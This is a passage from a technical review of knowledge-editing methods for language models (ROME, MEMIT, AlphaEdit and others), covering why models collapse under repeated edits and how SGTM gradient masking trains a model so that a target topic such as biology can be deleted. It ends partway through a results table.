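A positive covariance means that the two coordinates tend to have the same sign. The update has less effect on keys that follow this pattern, such as (0.6, 0.8), but more on some others. If the true covariance is 0.5, using it instead of the identity lowers the average squared spill-over from 1 to 0.75. ROME therefore minimises the average damage on text like the sample used to estimate C, but a fact with an unusual key may be damaged more. As with the calibration texts used in pruning, estimating C from English Wikipedia may give weaker protection for program code or Hindi.

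The fraction describes the output of one matrix, and later layers can respond to a change in that output in complicated ways. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME injects a very large signal at the edited layer, amplified 35-fold in GPT-2 XL, and that later attention layers then contribute far more to the answer than usual.

### Four measures of an edit

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define four measures in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Each is the share of prompts in a set on which the edited model behaves as it should.

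| Measure | Prompts | Example, if the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | those used for the edit | "The Space Needle is in the city of" should now give Paris |
| Generalisation | rephrased versions | "Where would you find the Space Needle?" should also give Paris |
| Locality | unrelated to the edit | answers about other Seattle buildings should stay the same |
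| Portability | those whose answers follow from the edit | the Space Needle should now be in France |

Studies often call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity", and some score them less strictly. Ren and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of about 22,000 false facts for testing edits, in which the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Its locality test uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and checks that the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

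Scores depend heavily on the choice of locality questions. The older zsRE set asks about randomly chosen facts, and every method that Meng and colleagues tried on it, including ROME and fine-tuning, scored between 23% and 25%. On CounterFact, the scores differed widely. The table shows results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL. Both fine-tuning methods train a single layer, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change.

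| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The fine-tuning methods lost either locality or generalisation, but ROME kept most of both. When the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to state that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two other editing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, while ROME left his field unchanged. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, a drawback that the locality and generalisation measures miss.

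None of the three columns measures portability. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle doesn't change its output for prompts about Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits.

### Spreading an edit over layers

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for inserting thousands of facts at once, differs from ROME in two ways. It doesn't force the layer to return the new values exactly, and it divides the edit among several layers. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the changes they need, the update for one layer is

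Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old knowledge more strongly and delivers less of the edit. For a single fact, this is the same as ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. The edited fact and every other fact receive proportionally less, so the ratio between them is still α.

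MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the change required in the residual stream at the last of these layers. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit alters the keys of later layers.

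Spreading the edit across layers reduces the risk that one badly chosen layer will cause large side effects. Suppose an unrelated fact has a spill-over fraction of 60% in one of the six layers and zero in the others. It would receive 60% of an edit written entirely in that layer, but about 10% of an edit split equally among all six. If the fraction is 20% in every layer, spreading the edit makes no difference. MEMIT's change at each layer is smaller than ROME's, but *One Mask to Rule Them All* found a similar surge in later attention layers after MEMIT edits.

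### Projecting an edit away from preserved knowledge

MEMIT balances the new fact against the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off by writing only in directions that the old keys don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and construct a projection P onto the directions at right angles to all of them, called the null space. Since PK₀ = 0, an update of the form ΔP leaves the layer's output for all these keys unchanged, however large the update is. For a single edit, their formula reduces to

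Δ = r k*ᵀP / (1 + k*ᵀPk*).

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only preserved key is (0.6, 0.8). P then keeps only the direction (0.8, −0.6), which has an overlap of 0.8 with k* = (1, 0). An edit along this direction does not affect the preserved fact, but to deliver the whole change to k*, it must alter the weights 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much as an edit without the projection. A second preserved key in any other direction would leave no free direction, so the edit would be impossible.

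Real models are close to this last case. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so the preserved keys use every direction at least a little and the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is no more than a small threshold τ, which Fang and colleagues set at 0.01. An update Δ confined to these directions can still change the preserved outputs by up to √τ·‖Δ‖ in total, or a tenth of the update's size when τ is 0.01. In Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

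*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the projection in the same model hardly changed efficacy, generalisation or locality. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix. Most of the protection came from a different term in AlphaEdit's objective, which penalises large changes to the weights. Lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions improved locality but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, because the edits needed some of the same directions.

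These experiments involved many edits in a row, so they don't measure the leakage from a single edit. But their results fit AlphaEdit's own. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, locality on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, even though 98.9% of the edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got 69.0%. AlphaEdit's locality was much better than MEMIT's 51.6%, but its edits still affected neighbouring facts.

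### Ripple effects

An ideal edit would change every answer that depends on the new fact and no others. The covariance matrix describes which activations occur together, not which facts follow from others. An edit can therefore change answers that should stay the same or fail to update answers that depend on the new fact.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called RippleEdits that tests for both failures. The researchers drew facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote logical rules for 54 relations such as "sibling" and "mother". The main text describes 4,000 edits, of which 2,000 add recent facts, 1,000 falsify random facts, and 1,000 falsify facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average, all about facts within two steps of the edited one. The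 researchers scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit.

The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy, averaged over the three groups of facts. In the examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Criterion | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also the new sibling's sibling | 26.5% | 29.0% |
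| Compositionality I | the profession of Prince's sibling changes | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) changes | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Two more criteria test whether the edit also applies to an alias, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", and whether the edited model still names Prince's existing siblings. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Averaged over all six criteria, the methods that edit weights scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the group of facts. ROME did better in larger models, up to 20 billion weights. Popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them, were harder in some respects. For example, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones.

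Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by an average of 29 points in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. The model could therefore often work out the consequences of a fact, but changing its weights didn't lead it to do so.

The low score for relation specificity is especially striking because the model answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. The spill-over formula suggests that the edit spreads because facts about the same subject can share a key. A transformer that processes text from left to right computes the key at the subject's last token from that token and the text before it. "Prince's sibling is" and "Prince's mother is" therefore produce the same key at "Prince", and α is exactly 1 for both. In the benchmark's own prompts, the relation often comes before the subject, so the keys differ somewhat, but ROME averages over random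 preceding texts so that the edit works in any context. AlphaEdit's projection can't separate two facts with the same key either. Only the choice of v* can protect the fact about Prince's mother, and ROME's second term covers only the general prompt "Prince is a".

The opposite failure also follows from the formula. The new sibling's name gives it a different key, so an edit to Prince may hardly affect the model's output about the sibling. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes using the similarity between two facts' gradients to indicate whether an edit to one will carry over to the other. For a single weight matrix, the gradient for a fact is an outer product gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between the keys times the cosine between the output gradients,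 so two logically connected facts with different keys would score low.

Both failures can affect the same question. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from GPT-2 XL after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 27% of cases, avoided answering in 31%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in 42%. In the last two groups, the edit had damaged the old fact without producing the new consequence.

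RippleEdits scores are hard to compare between models because the benchmark scores each method only on the edits that worked. Park and Jo ran 100 of the edits about popular subjects in their masked diffusion models and in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Between 18 and 99 of them passed the initial check, depending on the setting. The diffusion models scored within or above the range of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but on different subsets of edits. The benchmark also doesn't test distant facts, such as whether changing the capital of France alters the population of Poland.

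### The same fact in another language

Translation is a simple test of whether an edit carries over as it should, because only the wording of the fact changes. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English and measured the spill-over fraction for the same facts in four other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. Such low values mean that the edit largely failed to carry over to Hindi and Urdu, though they would be ideal for unrelated facts.

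After edits with AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Partial transfer of the edit to German can be enough to produce the high score there, because the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one.

A larger spill-over would not solve the problem completely. Let r₁ be the change written in English and r₂ the change that the other language needs. We can split r₂ into a part along r₁, with coefficient γ, and a part at right angles to it, r⊥. The other language receives αr₁, so the squared error, relative to the size of the English edit, is

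(γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖²/‖r₁‖².

If γ = 0.5, α = 0.05 and r⊥ is 0.8 times as long as r₁, the error is 0.20 + 0.64 = 0.84. Raising α to 0.5 removes the first term and leaves an error of 0.64. Verma and colleagues found that the second term was the main obstacle. When they trained the model to represent different languages more similarly, α rose substantially, but the transfer of edits improved only partly, and performance on other tasks fell somewhat.

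### Single edits that ruin a model

Some edits damage far more than related facts. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single ROME edit can make a language model collapse, so that it performs badly on all kinds of tasks. In *The Fall of ROME* (2024), they traced the collapse to an inconsistency between ROME's formula and its code.

The formula uses the same key k* throughout. The code used the averaged key k* in one place and the key k₀ of the subject without any preceding text in another:

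Δ = r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

This is the correct update for k*, apart from a small difference in r, divided by the spill-over fraction α(k₀). Usually k* and k₀ are similar, so α(k₀) is close to 1. If α(k₀) is 0.01, the code makes the edit 100 times as large so that k₀ receives the full change, which also makes the change at every other key 100 times its normal size. Such a small α(k₀) tends to occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the first token can attend only to itself and its key is very different from the key of the same word later in a text.

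Using the averaged key in both places prevents the huge updates. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a corrected version called r-ROME resolves the collapse, though performance still declines slowly as edits accumulate. These collapses are therefore weak evidence about whether facts are separable inside a model. The change to the matrix in a collapse is enormous, so an engineer can detect the problem by measuring the change before applying it.

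Even a correctly calculated edit can be large compared with a layer's normal signals. Ren and colleagues divide an edit's effect along each direction of a layer's output by the typical size of the activity in that direction. For example, if a direction normally carries a signal of 0.001, an edit that adds 0.01 is ten times as large as the signal. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they measured, the strongest direction was between about 4 million and 130 million times as strong as the weakest, and a single edit often exceeded the normal signal in many directions. They don't assume that the weak directions carry anything meaningful, so a large relative change in them may have little effect on what the model writes.

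## Making many edits to the same model

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, and edits that each do little harm can ruin it together. Every edit also slightly changes the values stored for unrelated facts. Suppose each edit shifts one such value by 0.5% of its length. If the shifts point in random directions, they largely cancel, and after 1,000 edits the value has moved by about 0.5% × √1,000, or 16% of its length. If they all point the same way, it has moved by 500%. So how closely the shifts align can matter as much as their size. The experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion weights, and much larger models may tolerate more edits or fewer.

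### How long editors last

Ren and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B one fact at a time, using questions from zsRE. The model wrote its answers freely, and a second language model judged whether they matched the new facts. The table shows reliability after different numbers of edits. MEND, the last method in the table, trains a separate network to predict the weight changes for each edit.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 50 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | Full set |
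| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model edited with MEMIT collapsed with little warning. It was only slightly less reliable after 500 edits than after 10, but by 1,000 edits it answered nothing correctly.

The researchers also tested two methods that store edits outside the original weights. GRACE keeps a list of entries and replaces a layer's activations with a stored value when the input matches one. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) keeps the new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and puts them in the prompt. These are the scores on all four measures after the full set of edits:

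| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no edits | 2.70% | 2.40% | 14.26% | 3.68% |
| ROME or MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49% | 55.50% | 8.38% | 8.56% |
| GRACE | 60.34% | 2.69% | 10.91% | 3.33% |
| SCR | 84.40% | 75.56% | 16.03% | 46.41% |

AlphaEdit scored 8.38% on locality, compared with 14.26% for the unedited model. The paper defines locality as agreement with the unedited model, but by that definition the unedited model would score 100%. The published scores therefore seem to measure how many unrelated questions a model answers correctly. If so, AlphaEdit kept about three fifths of the original performance. In a stricter check that compared the exact text, only 1.3% of the answers to unrelated questions were identical to the original ones after the full series of AlphaEdit edits. This figure overstates the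 damage, because harmless changes of wording count as differences.

AlphaEdit did much worse on a second set of facts, about popular subjects from Wikidata. Its reliability was 30.5%, and locality fell from 30.2% to 1.3%. Its results also depended heavily on the model and the settings. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, long series of AlphaEdit edits reduced every score to nearly zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising one regularisation coefficient from 1 to 10 increased reliability on zsRE from 37.2% to 66.7%.

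A model can keep its general abilities even when the edits don't work well. Ren and colleagues tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 53.5% before editing, 53.1% after 100 edits with AlphaEdit, and zero after 100 edits with ROME. But AlphaEdit's reliability on this model was only 46%. In one failed edit, the researchers tried to change the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The model's chain of thought started with "Dagobert?" and then went on to a different answer, Clovis I.

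### Distortion in low-variance directions

Ren and colleagues trace the collapse to directions in which a layer's output normally varies very little. They record the output on n texts, subtract the average, and find the principal directions of the result. If σ_k is the singular value for direction k, the typical size of the activity there is σ_k/√n. When an edit changes the output by c_k along that direction, the relative change is

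R_k = √n·|c_k| / σ_k.

Among changes of equal size, those in the directions with the least natural variance therefore cause the largest relative distortion.

In the worst case, every edit pushes the output the same way along direction k, so after T edits R_k is T times its value after one. If the pushes have random signs, R_k grows only as √T. Both calculations assume that the principal directions stay fixed. The researchers found that the weak directions rotate quickly as edits accumulate, so the linear law describes at most the early part of a series.

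To test the account, they compared the median R_k with the model's scores as the number of edits grew. For ROME, larger distortion went with worse scores on all four measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For MEMIT, the correlations were −0.96 with reliability, −0.81 with portability and −0.73 with locality, but the correlation with generalisation wasn't significant. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because distortion and damage both increase with the number of edits and would correlate even if something else caused the damage.

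For AlphaEdit, the distortion measure did not significantly predict any of the four scores. Its correlation was −0.20 with reliability and 0.03 with locality. When the researchers summarised the distortion in other ways, the only significant correlations for AlphaEdit linked greater distortion to better generalisation. They suggest that the link may be weak because AlphaEdit's projection is designed to keep edits away from existing knowledge.

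A model can still work when the distortion from editing is larger than the normal signal. In the DeepSeek model, R_k was above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions at layer 10 after one edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, yet the model was as good at mathematics after ten AlphaEdit edits as before. The average R_k after one edit was 332 for all three methods, so it doesn't show which will fail first. The paper treats a large R_k as a sign of risk rather than failure.

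### Damage in the dominant directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, blame damage to the strongest directions instead. They decompose the weight matrix itself into a sum

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

in which each term takes the part of the input along v_i, multiplies it by σ_i and writes the result along u_i. In Llama 3 8B, they kept only the strongest terms, enough to make up 5% of the sum of all the σ_i. This preserved about 62.6% of the model's original performance on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They also added random changes of equal size to different parts of the spectrum. Changes to the strongest input directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

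The researchers then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100. Editing success and GLUE performance fell rapidly after the tenth batch and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth, when the dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. But the dominant part of the matrix as a whole drifted sharply only after about the fifteenth batch, when performance was already falling. Smaller rotations may be enough to start the decline, since these directions are so sensitive, but the decline could also have another cause.

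The two accounts seem to contradict each other because one decomposes the activations and the other decomposes the weights. If a linear layer's inputs have covariance C, its outputs have covariance WCWᵀ. The two sets of output directions coincide if C is the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The variance along u_i is then σ_i². In general, a weak direction in the weights can carry a strong signal if the inputs along it are large.

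Even where the directions coincide, relative distortion and damage to performance are different quantities. Suppose a layer's output has a typical size of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and an edit adds 0.5 in both. The relative change is 5% in the first and 500% in the second. If the next layer adds the two numbers, each change shifts its result by 0.5. The large relative change does more harm only if later layers amplify the weak direction, so both sets of measurements could be right.

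The accounts suggest different repairs. Zhang and colleagues propose a filter called REVIVE that removes the part of each edit that reads from or writes to the dominant directions of the original matrix. This pushes edits towards the weak directions, which should make collapse worse if distortion there is the main cause. With the filter, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 83.45% on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, and the paper reports tests with up to 20,000. This is evidence that the dominant directions matter, but the filter also makes each edit smaller, which could help regardless of which directions matter.

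### Edits that make later edits larger

The linear law for R_k assumes that every edit is about the same size. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, found that edits grow as a series goes on. If C in ROME's formula is the identity matrix, the size of the edited matrix follows

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖²,

where v_old is the value that the layer returned before the edit and v* is the new one. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, both values became longer as the matrix grew, but the new ones did so faster. Each edit thus enlarges the matrix, and a larger matrix leads to a larger next edit.

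This feedback makes the growth roughly exponential. If each edit increases ‖W‖² by 0.1%, ‖W‖² is 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 edits and nearly 150 times after 5,000. Limiting the size of each weight change doesn't necessarily stop the growth, because the new values can still get longer from one edit to the next.

Their repair, norm anchoring, rescales every new value to a fixed length before writing it into the weights. Trial edits on the unedited model determine this length. If the matrix grows, the old values tend to become longer than the fixed length, and by the same formula the next edit shrinks the matrix.

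Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this with all 20,877 facts in CounterFact, edited one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods lost nearly all their GLUE performance within about 4,000 edits. With norm anchoring, most GLUE tasks stayed stable to the end, although one declined noticeably. The editing scores at the end of the series were:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
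| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no edits | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| norm anchoring | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

MEMIT's 51% efficacy doesn't mean that half its edits worked, because CounterFact only tests which of the two answers is more probable. If a ruined model's preference no longer depended on the question, its efficacy and locality would add up to 100%, as MEMIT's do almost exactly.

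Where norm anchoring prevented collapse, it still didn't prevent side effects, and locality fell by 29 points. With MEMIT, the anchor delayed collapse from 400 edits to about 1,500, and only AlphaEdit with the anchor lasted for the whole series. The anchor helped less in Qwen2.5 7B, where AlphaEdit without it still had an efficacy of 84.6% and a locality of 69.0% at the end.

MEMIT breaks down after about 400 edits in this study, between 500 and 1,000 in Ren and colleagues' study, and at some point after 1,000 in Zhang and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues made their edits in batches of 100, so they changed the weights only 20 times. The number of edits is therefore a weak measure of an editor's robustness without the batch size and scoring method.

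### Protecting earlier edits

An editor can also reduce the overlap between edits by treating the keys of earlier ones as knowledge to preserve. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues analyse a version of MEMIT that does this. If K₀ holds the keys of ordinary facts, the update at step t is

Δ_t = r_t k_tᵀ (k_t k_tᵀ + Σ_{s<t} k_s k_sᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the sum over s adds the keys of all previous edits.

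Suppose the first edit has the key (1, 0), the second has the key (0.6, 0.8), and λK₀K₀ᵀ is 0.1 times the identity matrix. Without the sum over earlier keys, the second edit affects the first fact 60% as much as it affects the second. Including the sum reduces this to about 8%.

It is less obvious why this should also protect general abilities. Liu and colleagues prove that the total change to the weights is smaller when the editor takes earlier keys into account, provided that the edits don't pull the weights in opposite directions. The total of 10,000 equal-sized updates is 100 times as large as a single update if they are all at right angles to one another, and 10,000 times as large if they all point in the same direction. Penalising every change more heavily and protecting random keys instead of the earlier ones are simpler ways of keeping the weights close to the original. Both helped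 somewhat but made the edits less successful.

BetaEdit combines this protection with AlphaEdit's projection. It also penalizes the leakage that the projection allows, and recalculates the projection about every 1,000 edits to cover the newly edited facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made one at a time, the new answer was the most probable one in 73.2% of cases. Locality was 10.2%, compared with 21.8% for the unedited model, so BetaEdit also damaged many unrelated facts. AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored zero on both measures, even with their earlier edits protected. On zsRE, however, the protected version of MEMIT had an efficacy of 93.2% after 10,000 edits. BetaEdit's 73.2% isn't comparable with the 98.0% for norm anchoring, because that measure only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

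BetaEdit works best if every edit concerns a different subject, because facts about the same subject can share a key, and protecting one then blocks changes to the other. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they edited at the last token of each prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of at the subject. Even with protection for earlier edits, efficacy in Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% when they edited at the subject. After 2,000 edits at the last token, the model was ruined. The problem doesn't arise in CounterFact and zsRE because their edits have distinct subjects, but updating a model with the news would often mean changing several facts about the same person.

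### Rotating the weights

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) edits weights by multiplication instead of addition. Its method, MOSE, multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the layer's outputs without changing their lengths. RW has the same singular values as W, so the matrix's norm and condition number stay the same after any number of edits.

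To find R, the method minimises

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts. The first term keeps ordinary outputs in place, and the second moves the outputs for the edited facts towards their new values. This is a standard problem with an exact solution. The researchers report that MOSE improved performance on series of edits by 12.08% over existing methods and kept 95.73% of general abilities, in models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

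A stable norm doesn't by itself show that a model's knowledge is intact. Multiplying W by a random rotation would leave the norm and the condition number unchanged, but it would ruin the layer, because the outputs would no longer point in the directions that later layers were trained to use. The first term in the objective therefore has to protect other facts. The side effects of a rotation also spread differently from those of a ROME edit, which depend on the keys. A rotation acts on outputs, so it treats two facts with the same value alike, even if their keys have nothing in common. Rotating the value for one building from Seattle towards Paris could also move the values for other Seattle buildings.

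### What it costs to keep edits outside the weights

GRACE and SCR don't change the model's weights, so they avoid cumulative damage to them. Ren and colleagues found that SCR had a higher average score than every weight editor in their tests with zsRE and Wikidata facts, though it wasn't best on every measure. For example, after a single edit to Qwen3-14B, ROME had a reliability of 68.5% and SCR 49.3%, but after the full series, ROME's reliability had fallen to 0.1% and SCR's had risen to 85.4%.

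GRACE trades flexibility for stability. In Llama 3.1 8B, its generalisation score was 2.69%, barely above the unedited model's 2.40%, so the edits almost never applied to a rephrased question. They also didn't help with questions whose answers follow from the new fact. GRACE could suit a system that receives the same queries in the same words, but it does little when people phrase their questions differently.

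SCR handles rephrased questions much better but takes longer to answer. With 1,000 stored facts, each answer took 1.75 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for a model edited with AlphaEdit. However, AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds to make each edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time, so 1,000 weight edits would save time overall only after about 15,000 questions. A busy service reaches that number quickly, so AlphaEdit can still be the better choice if only speed matters.

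Retrieval also gets less accurate as the store grows. SCR's reliability fell gradually, from 97.0% with 10 edits to 84.4% with the full set. The retrieved text can also affect unrelated answers. After the full set of edits, only 46% of these answers matched the original model's exactly, compared with 100% for GRACE in the same test.

Combining editing with retrieval didn't help much. When Ren and colleagues gave the same retrieved text to a model edited with AlphaEdit, its portability after the full series of edits was 26.8%, compared with 46.4% for the unedited model with retrieval. A model ruined by ROME edits scored zero even with the right facts in its prompt.

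External storage is also unsuitable for removing knowledge, because the old fact remains in the weights. Anyone who can run the model without the store can still extract it.

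## Training a model so that a part can be removed

Unlearning and pruning have to work with whatever structure ordinary training produced. A developer who knows in advance what a model should later lose can instead train it to store that knowledge in one part, then delete that part. In the two studies that provide most of the evidence here, the models trained this way had at most 254 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

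### Gradient routing and SGTM

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data, but filtering needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant texts. Only 44% of the texts it flags are relevant, so using it would discard over 8% of the training data. A more selective classifier would discard less data but miss more of the relevant texts.

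Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps these texts in the training data but controls which weights they can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a successor called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which works as follows:

1. In every layer, set aside a few components for the target knowledge, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.
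2. Sort the training texts into a forget set, a retain set and an unlabelled set, which holds everything the classifier is unsure about.
3. On forget texts, run the whole network and compute all the gradients, then set the gradients of the other weights to zero. Only the set-aside weights change.
4. On retain texts, run the network with the set-aside weights at zero. Only the other weights change.
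5. On unlabelled texts, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set the set-aside weights to zero permanently.

Without step 4, the rest of the network could come to rely on the set-aside neurons for ordinary text, and deleting them would then hurt its performance on that text.

The original gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations instead of the weights. An MLP layer's output is a sum Σ m_i v_i, where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i holds its outgoing weights. Blocking the gradient at m_i stops a forget text from changing the neuron's incoming weights. But the gradient for v_i is m_i times the gradient at the layer's output, so the text can still change the outgoing weights. Earlier layers also lose the part of the gradient that would have flowed back through neuron i, which distorts their training. SGTM avoids both problems because it computes every gradient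 normally and then discards some of them.

### Absorption

SGTM tolerates missing labels because of absorption: the model also stores most of what it learns from unlabelled texts about the target in the set-aside weights. To see one way this can happen, suppose the model's output on a target text is f + r, where f comes from the set-aside weights and r from the rest, and the right output is 1. Labelled texts train only f, and suppose they have raised it to 0.9 while r is still 0. An unlabelled text then trains both. The gradient is the same for each, so both rise by the same amount, to f = 0.95 and r = 0.05. Deleting f leaves 5% of the output. If a filter had removed the labelled texts, the rest of the network would have learned the whole output from the unlabelled text, and r would be 1.

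Shilov and colleagues also expect absorption to reinforce itself. Once the set-aside neurons have learned about a subject from labelled texts, the model should rely on them for unlabelled texts on that subject, so those texts should produce larger gradients in them. The researchers checked this in a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the target. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text in the set-aside weights, but gradients of similar size in the other weights. Gradient size alone therefore doesn't explain why the other weights learned so little Spanish, and the researchers suspect that gradient direction matters too.

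### How much knowledge leaks

To measure what absorption misses, Shilov and colleagues hid the labels of some Spanish stories. They then worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to match the SGTM model's Spanish ability after deletion. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the SGTM run. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For a data filter, leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

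The researchers repeated this with models of four sizes, from 8 to 64 million weights, and the larger models consistently leaked less. In the largest, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

This trend covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and a model with 7 billion weights is over 100 times as large as the largest one tested. Size alone may not explain the trend, because the larger models also had more training data and a smaller share of set-aside neurons. The number of these neurons stayed at 64 per layer while the layers grew, so their share fell from 12.5% to about 3%. Spanish was a favourable target because it has a distinctive vocabulary, and the researchers didn't measure leakage for biology.

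Leakage is also a ratio. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, a model eight times as large sees eight times as much unlabelled text, so the total amount that leaks falls only if the ratio falls by more than a factor of eight. The trend is a reason to test SGTM on larger models, but it isn't enough to predict how much a very large one would leak.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

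Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Of the remaining articles, 10% were the retain set and 90% were unlabelled. Many of the unlabelled articles probably contain some biology, since the classifier labels whole articles.

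The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's final loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that ordinary training would reach the same loss with 95% less computation. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed in later training to match the unfiltered model. It includes RMU, a standard unlearning method, which they applied to the unfiltered model.

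| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
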